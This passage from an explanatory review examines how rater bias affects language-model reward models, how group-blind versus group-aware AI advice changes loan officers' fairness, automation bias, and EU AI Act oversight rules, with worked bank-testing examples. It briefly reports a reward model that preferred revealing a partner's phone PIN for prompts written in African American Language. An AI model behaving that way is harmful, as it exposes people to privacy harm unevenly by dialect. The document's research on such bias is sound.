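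*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full test with real raters. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black raters'.

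The way the researchers processed the ratings also affected toxicity. Keeping every rating reduced it by about 53% more than using the majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. However, all the raters used the five-point scale, and the researchers later converted their answers to yes or no. People who are asked a yes-or-no question might answer differently.

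Ali and colleagues measured what the models wrote, but not whether the models served some users worse than others. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Rejected Dialects*. They tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in White Mainstream English, the dialect often treated as standard, and on the same pairs translated by software into African American Language. All 17 were worse at picking the preferred answer in the translated version, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. One model correctly preferred a refusal when a prompt in White Mainstream English asked for a partner's phone PIN, but preferred the answer that revealed the PIN when the prompt was in African American Language.

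Clumsy translation may explain part of this difference. In a separate test, all 17 models gave higher scores to White Mainstream English than to the software's translations, but with texts written by people, 11 of the 17 tended to score White Mainstream English lower. Mire and colleagues also couldn't trace the accuracy gap to particular raters, because developers publish little about who rates the training data.

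| Study | Measured a bias or group difference in ratings | Followed it into a trained model | Measured outcomes for groups of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *Are we chasing ghosts?* | Yes | No | No |
| *ModelCitizens* | Yes | No | No |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Yes | Reward model | No |
| Horter and colleagues | Simulated | Language model | No |
| Ali and colleagues | Yes | Language model | No |
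| Mire and colleagues | No | Tested existing reward models | Yes, by dialect |

None of these studies traces a bias in real raters through a trained model to worse results for a group of users.

### How to compare ways of collecting choices

Suppose a bank wants to train software on its loan officers' decisions and suspects that hurried decisions are more biased. It could test this as follows:

1. Take a set of old applications and assign the applicant's group at random, so that the two groups' files are alike on average.
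2. Randomly divide the officers. Half decide quickly and half have no time limit, with everything else the same.
3. Ask officers to judge a separate set of files with full information, plenty of time and a chance to revise their answers. These considered decisions are the reference.
4. Train the same kind of system on equal numbers of quick and unhurried decisions. Repeat this with different samples of officers, and again with the group labels shuffled, to see how large a gap chance can produce.
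5. Run every system on the files from step 3 and compare the gaps in approval rates.

The results might look like this:

| Decisions | Gap in approval rates between groups A and B |
|---|---|
| Officers, quick | 7 points |
| System trained on quick decisions | 11 points |
| Officers, unhurried | 5 points |
| System trained on unhurried decisions | 6 points |
| Officers, considered (the reference) | 4 points |

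Haste adds 2 points to the officers' gap but 5 to the system's, so training has magnified the effect of haste. If systems trained on shuffled labels show gaps of up to 2 points in either direction, the 5-point difference between the two systems is probably real, but the 2-point difference between the better system and the reference could be due to chance.

A chatbot company could do the same with raters who have a strict hourly quota and raters who don't. It would train a reward model on each set of ratings and compare the two models' accuracy for users who write in different dialects.

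### When considered choices are prejudiced too

The Chilean loan officers kept discriminating after learning women's true repayment rates, so a system that perfectly reproduced their considered decisions would discriminate too. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate choices can contain prejudice and that nobody can know a person's true preferences with certainty. Their comparison can show how much bias haste adds, but not that deliberate choices are fair.

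*The Inversion Problem* notes that quick judgements can be better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. For example, an experienced officer who spots a forged payslip at a glance may wrongly decide it is genuine if she has to think for longer.

A system that overrides people's choices also risks being paternalistic. Horter and colleagues recognise this risk, and argue that their method reinterprets choices only where psychologists have long documented errors. This defence is reasonable when a question has a correct answer, as in probability puzzles, but weaker when the question is whose posts someone would rather see. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people work out what they want. This leaves the choice with the person,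 who may still reach a prejudiced conclusion.

Considered choice is a good standard for the smart pantry because the owner is the one who eats the Doritos. But a loan decision mostly affects the applicant, who is entitled to fair treatment whatever the officer would prefer on reflection. In the bank's experiment, the two groups' files were alike on average, so the 4-point gap in the considered decisions is discrimination. The bank should aim for a gap of zero, even if its officers would stand by every decision.

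## Testing fairness when people decide with AI advice

Suppose the bank trains a system whose predictions show no gap between the two groups. If loan officers make the final decisions, those decisions may still show a gap that a test of the system alone would miss, because each officer combines the prediction with what she already believes.

Researchers encountered this problem early in American criminal courts, where some judges see a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Garrett and Monahan (2018) found that judges differed widely in how much they relied on such scores. Green and Chen (2019) ran an online experiment on how risk scores affect people's accuracy and bias, and Imai and colleagues (2020) studied how giving scores to judges affects the fairness of pre-trial decisions. While these researchers studied what happens when people receive advice, Gillis, McLaughlin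 and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked whether the information used to produce the advice matters, by comparing group-blind advice, a prediction computed without information on group membership, with group-aware advice, which uses it.

### Why group-blind advice can leave a gap

Suppose an officer estimates applicants' creditworthiness on a 100-point scale. Among applicants with identical files, she expects group A to average 70 and group B to average 60. The true averages are 72 and 70, so she believes the gap is 10 points when it is 2. She dislikes neither group and wants her estimates to be accurate.

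Individual scores have a variance of 100 around their group's average. The officer is also unsure of each group's average, with a variance of 25. An AI system shows her the average score of past applicants with the same file, half from each group.

Group-aware advice gives the average for the applicant's own group. Under Bayes' rule, she moves from her own estimate towards the advice by the fraction

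$$w = \frac{\frac{n}{2}\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of past applicants, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual scores (100) and $\tau^2$ is her uncertainty (25). With 8 past applicants, $w$ is 100/200, or 0.5. She moves halfway, from 70 to 71 for group A and from 60 to 65 for group B, which leaves a gap of 6. With 80 past applicants, $w$ is 0.91 and the gap falls to 2.7. If $\delta$ is the gap she believes in and $\Delta$ is the true gap, the average gap in her decisions is

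$$(1-w)\,\delta + w\,\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\delta + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2\Delta}{\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2}$$

Group-blind advice gives one average for everybody, here 71. She had expected 65, so she learns that her estimates were too low overall, but not which group she had underestimated. With 8 past applicants, she raises both estimates by 3 points, to 73 and 63. More data would bring her estimates closer to the truth overall, but the gap between the two would stay at 10 points.

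The table also includes the case where the system decides alone. The error columns show the average squared error minus 100, the part due to unpredictable differences between individuals.

| Who decides | Gap, 8 past cases | Gap, 80 past cases | Avoidable error, 8 cases | Avoidable error, 80 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, group-blind | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| AI alone, group-aware | 2 | 2 | 25 | 2.5 |
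| Officer alone | 10 | 10 | 52 | 52 |
| Officer with group-blind advice | 10 | 10 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| Officer with group-aware advice | 6 | 2.7 | 19.3 | 2.5 |

If the bank automates the decision, leaving out group membership removes the gap. It also makes these predictions slightly more accurate, because pooling the groups doubles the data behind each estimate. With more than 100 past cases, the aware predictions, which use group membership, would be more accurate, and the bank would have to weigh accuracy against disparity. But if an officer who overestimates the gap makes the decision, in the example she makes smaller errors and leaves a smaller gap with aware advice, whichever sample the bank uses.

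Gillis and colleagues prove that a similar reversal occurs in large samples for many other kinds of belief. But the reversal depends on the officer believing the gap is larger than it is. If she believed the groups were equal, group-aware advice would create a gap of 1 point with 8 past cases and 1.8 with 80. The reversal also depends on her being willing to learn. If her uncertainty had a variance of 1 instead of 25, advice based on 80 cases would reduce the gap only from 10 to 7.7.

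The model also leaves out officers who dislike a group, and better information may not change their decisions, as the Chilean loan officers showed. It assumes that the past data are unbiased. If earlier discrimination lowered group B's recorded scores, an officer given aware advice would learn the result of that discrimination as if it were a fact about applicants. Using group membership may also be illegal, however well it works.

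Still, withholding information from people can backfire in practice. Agan and Starr (2018) found that racial discrimination in callbacks increased when employers stopped asking about criminal records on job applications. A plausible explanation is that some employers relied instead on their beliefs about which groups were likely to have a record.

### What happened when people received each kind of advice

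Gillis and colleagues tested their prediction on 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about how well 207 men and 189 women from an earlier study had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for other test-takers, and earned more for accurate guesses.

The researchers randomly varied which group that average covered. Some participants saw the average for everyone, others for people in the same age range, and others for people with the same age range and education. Each average either combined men and women or covered only the test-taker's gender.

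Participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better, although women actually had. Among participants who saw separate averages, the guesses for women and men did not differ significantly. This looks like the predicted result, in which group-aware advice removes a disparity that blind advice leaves in place.

These figures, however, are weighted to match the test-takers' real mix of ages and education, and fewer of the women than the men had a four-year degree. The 24 profiles that participants judged had the same mix for both genders. In a direct comparison of those profiles, participants with combined averages rated men and women about the same, while those with separate averages rated women higher.

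In this balanced comparison, group-aware advice made the guesses more accurate but widened the gap between women and men. This comparison also tests the model more closely, because the model is about people who differ only in their group. Participants had little prejudice against women who were otherwise similar to the men, so the advice had little prejudice to correct. They seem instead to have misjudged how age and education relate to maths scores for each gender.

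The experiment therefore supports the idea that people learn about group differences from group-aware advice. It gives much weaker support for using such advice to reduce disparity between similar people. The September 2023 version labels the experiment preliminary and incomplete.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's research centre ran a larger test with people who make such decisions for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for work. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

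The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict which applicants would do best. The "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 got advice from the fair AI and 477 got advice from the generic one. Both AIs graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers warned people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. All the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose did well.

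Participants relied surprisingly little on the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded the first applicant two points higher overall, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but participants with an AI earned no more than those without one.

Yet the advice still affected who got chosen:

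| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic AI reversed the participants' preference for women, even though they had received a warning and often ignored its advice. A low rate of agreement with an AI is therefore poor evidence that its bias has no effect.

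It is unclear why the fair AI reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Participants had rated nationality as more important than gender, so they may have been less willing to give up their preferences about it. German and Italian participants also tended to prefer people of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test these explanations. They found that participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. This eases the worry that people might use fair advice as a neutral starting point and then discriminate more precisely.

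The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends providing that guidance, monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These suggestions are sensible, but the experiment didn't test any of them.

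### Two models of how people use advice

The formula assumes the officer treats group-blind advice as evidence about the average applicant, so the advice never changes the gap she believes exists between groups. The nationality result fits this prediction, but the gender result doesn't.

A simpler decision model might explain the difference. Suppose an officer averages her own estimate with the AI's, without considering what the AI's figure measures. Her own estimates have a gap of 10 and group-blind advice has a gap of 0, so the averages have a gap of 5.

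| Gap in the officer's decisions | Group-blind advice | Group-aware advice |
|---|---|---|
| She updates by Bayes' rule (8 past cases) | 10 | 6 |
| She averages her estimate with the AI's | 5 | 6 |

The two models make the same prediction for group-aware advice but opposite predictions about which kind of advice leaves the smaller gap. A bank that tested only group-aware advice couldn't distinguish the models. If it also tested group-blind advice, it could see which model predicts the gap better, and therefore which kind of advice to give its officers.

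How the bank presents the advice may affect which model applies. The Commission's participants could see that the fair AI gave gender and nationality no weight, and they knew that its designers wanted to prevent discrimination. They could not have learned this from a bare average, and it may have led some of them to stop favouring women.

Neither model allows for an officer whose trust in the advice depends on the applicant's group. Suppose an AI recommends approving 60% of applicants in each of two groups, A and B. An officer follows all of its advice, except that she rejects a fifth of the group B applicants it recommends approving. She therefore approves 60% of group A but only 48% of group B. This 12-point gap would not show up in the AI's recommendation rates or in how often she follows its advice overall, which is 94% of the time if the groups are equally large.

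A reliance model for fairness therefore has to predict how people respond to each kind of advice for each group. A model that predicts most individual decisions correctly could still mispredict the gap between groups. Li and Yin put their models to a cruder test by using them to alter explanations, and the altered explanations widened the gaps between groups on most tasks, as intended.

### Measuring over-reliance

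Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychologists mainly see automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, as a problem of attention, and that it was well documented in aviation long before modern AI. Tiredness, heavy workloads, poor training and screen design can all contribute. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. The Commission's participants leaned towards algorithm aversion.

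Counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't measure automation bias, because they may have reached the same answer alone. A better method is to have people answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. People show automation bias when they switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* to study base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. They asked 46 laypeople to decide from a list of symptoms whether fictional patients in Europe had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions made clear that colds were extremely common and dengue very rare.

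Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two AIs. One AI was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on a set in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The researchers chose the cases participants judged so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

| What participants did | Balanced AI | Mostly dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong and switched to the AI's correct answer | 55% | 12% |
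| Started right and switched to the AI's wrong answer | 42% | 25% |

People apparently noticed a problem with the second AI and trusted it less, even when it was right. But its advice still doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced AI's advice. As the session went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice for a case, which suggests that they had picked up the AI's bias.

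That last finding comes from an analysis the researchers added after registering their plans, so it needs to be replicated. Participants showed little base-rate neglect for dengue at the start, although they guessed influenza about as often as colds. The AI may therefore have introduced a new error more than it amplified an existing one. The study didn't compare groups of patients, so it can't show whether the error would harm some groups more than others.

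### When more decisions look like more fairness

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) compared groups in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to decide whether to grant parole to people described in profiles adapted from real criminal records. The researchers had altered the records so that reoffending was equally common in every group.

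Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. For each participant, the researchers calculated how much the accuracy of decisions differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, regardless of which group's decisions were more accurate.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
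|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The gaps shrank a lot, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. But the number of decisions also doubled from each condition to the next. Someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates will often do better on one group by chance. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

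If every participant were unbiased and right 60% of the time about both groups, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The reported gaps are no larger. The researchers say that they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers beforehand and found it non-significant, but by this calculation the unequal numbers could account for the whole improvement.

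Other features of the study limit the result. The AI's recommendations were simulated and right only half the time, so following them couldn't improve anyone's accuracy. The bias charts came from a random number generator. Participants rated the version with charts 65 out of 100 for usability, compared with 76 for deciding alone. The charts might still work, but a study would need equal numbers of decisions in every condition and a measure that keeps the direction of each gap to show that they do.

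### What Article 14 requires

European law relies on human oversight to protect people from biased AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Act seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names.

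The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 so that Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Annex III includes AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so the 2027 date applies to most of the decisions discussed here.

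Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, even though the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of its causes. For example, a bank, not the software company, decides how many files its officers must review in a day. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include making those people aware of automation bias, though this isn't stated in the text.

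Enforcement will be difficult too. One bad decision rarely proves that an officer relied too much on a machine, so an investigator needs many decisions or an expert's review of the working conditions. The investigator may also have no agreed correct answer to compare the decisions with. Suppose a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below a four-fifths threshold, but the person overseeing the tool might still consider the process fair.

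Making people aware of automation bias may also be the wrong goal. The professionals in the Commission's study knew from a warning that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and its recommendations still changed their choices. The warning was about discrimination rather than automation bias, so the study doesn't directly test Article 14, but it gives little reason to expect an on-screen notice to help much. A provider that warns officers too strongly could also make them ignore good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being prepared should refer to current research on how people use AI, including research on biases other than over-reliance.

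Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, makes testing easier but doesn't require it. It allows deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards.

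### Testing the officer, the AI and both together

A bank that wants to know how AI advice affects fairness needs to measure the officer alone, the AI alone and the two together. It could do so as follows:

1. Collect old loans whose results are known, with equal numbers from groups A and B, and keep them out of the AI's training data.
2. Randomly assign files to three conditions: the officer alone, the officer with group-blind advice, and the officer with group-aware advice. Give every officer the same number of files in each condition, in random order, with pay that rewards accurate decisions.
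3. Run both versions of the AI on the same files, turning each prediction into a decision with a threshold chosen beforehand.
4. For every condition, calculate accuracy and the approval rates of each group, separately for borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. Keep the sign of each gap, so that chance differences cancel out.
5. On a separate set of files, record officers' answers before and after they see the advice. Compare how often they accept approvals and rejections for each group.

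Step 5 uses a separate set because officers may use the advice differently if they have to commit to an answer first. If law or policy rules out group-aware advice for real decisions, the bank should consult a lawyer before including such advice even in a test.

Here are some invented results, for files in which half the borrowers in each group repaid:

| Who decides | Repaid: approved, A and B | Defaulted: approved, A and B | Gap among those who repaid | Accuracy |
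|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 70%, 58% | 40%, 34% | 12 points | 63.5% |
| AI alone, group-blind | 74%, 72% | 30%, 32% | 2 points | 71% |
| AI alone, group-aware | 76%, 71% | 28%, 27% | 5 points | 73% |
| Officer with group-blind advice | 75%, 63% | 34%, 30% | 12 points | 68.5% |
| Officer with group-aware advice | 75%, 69% | 32%, 30% | 6 points | 70.5% |

An auditor who tested only the AI would prefer the group-blind version, because its gap is 2 points and the group-aware version's is 5. But when officers make the decisions, the group-blind version leaves their original 12-point gap unchanged, while the group-aware version halves it and is more accurate.

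In this example, either version of the AI would also be more accurate and produce less disparity without the officers. The bank might still have good reasons to keep them. Officers may learn things in interviews that never reach the file, and a test on old files can't measure the value of that information. But the bank could no longer justify human oversight by saying that it makes these decisions fairer.

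The bank would need about 1,800 decisions on repaid loans from each group in each advice condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between gaps of 12 and 6 points. With equal numbers of repaid and defaulted loans, that means about 7,200 files per condition, or 180 for each of 40 officers. The bank could use fewer files by including fewer defaulted loans, but officers might then notice that nearly everyone repays.

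Because of the selective labels problem, the results also apply only to the kinds of applicant the bank used to approve. If past officers rejected group B's borderline applicants more often, the test will include few of the cases where advice could matter most. The bank could partly fill this gap by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject and seeing who repays, though some of them would default.
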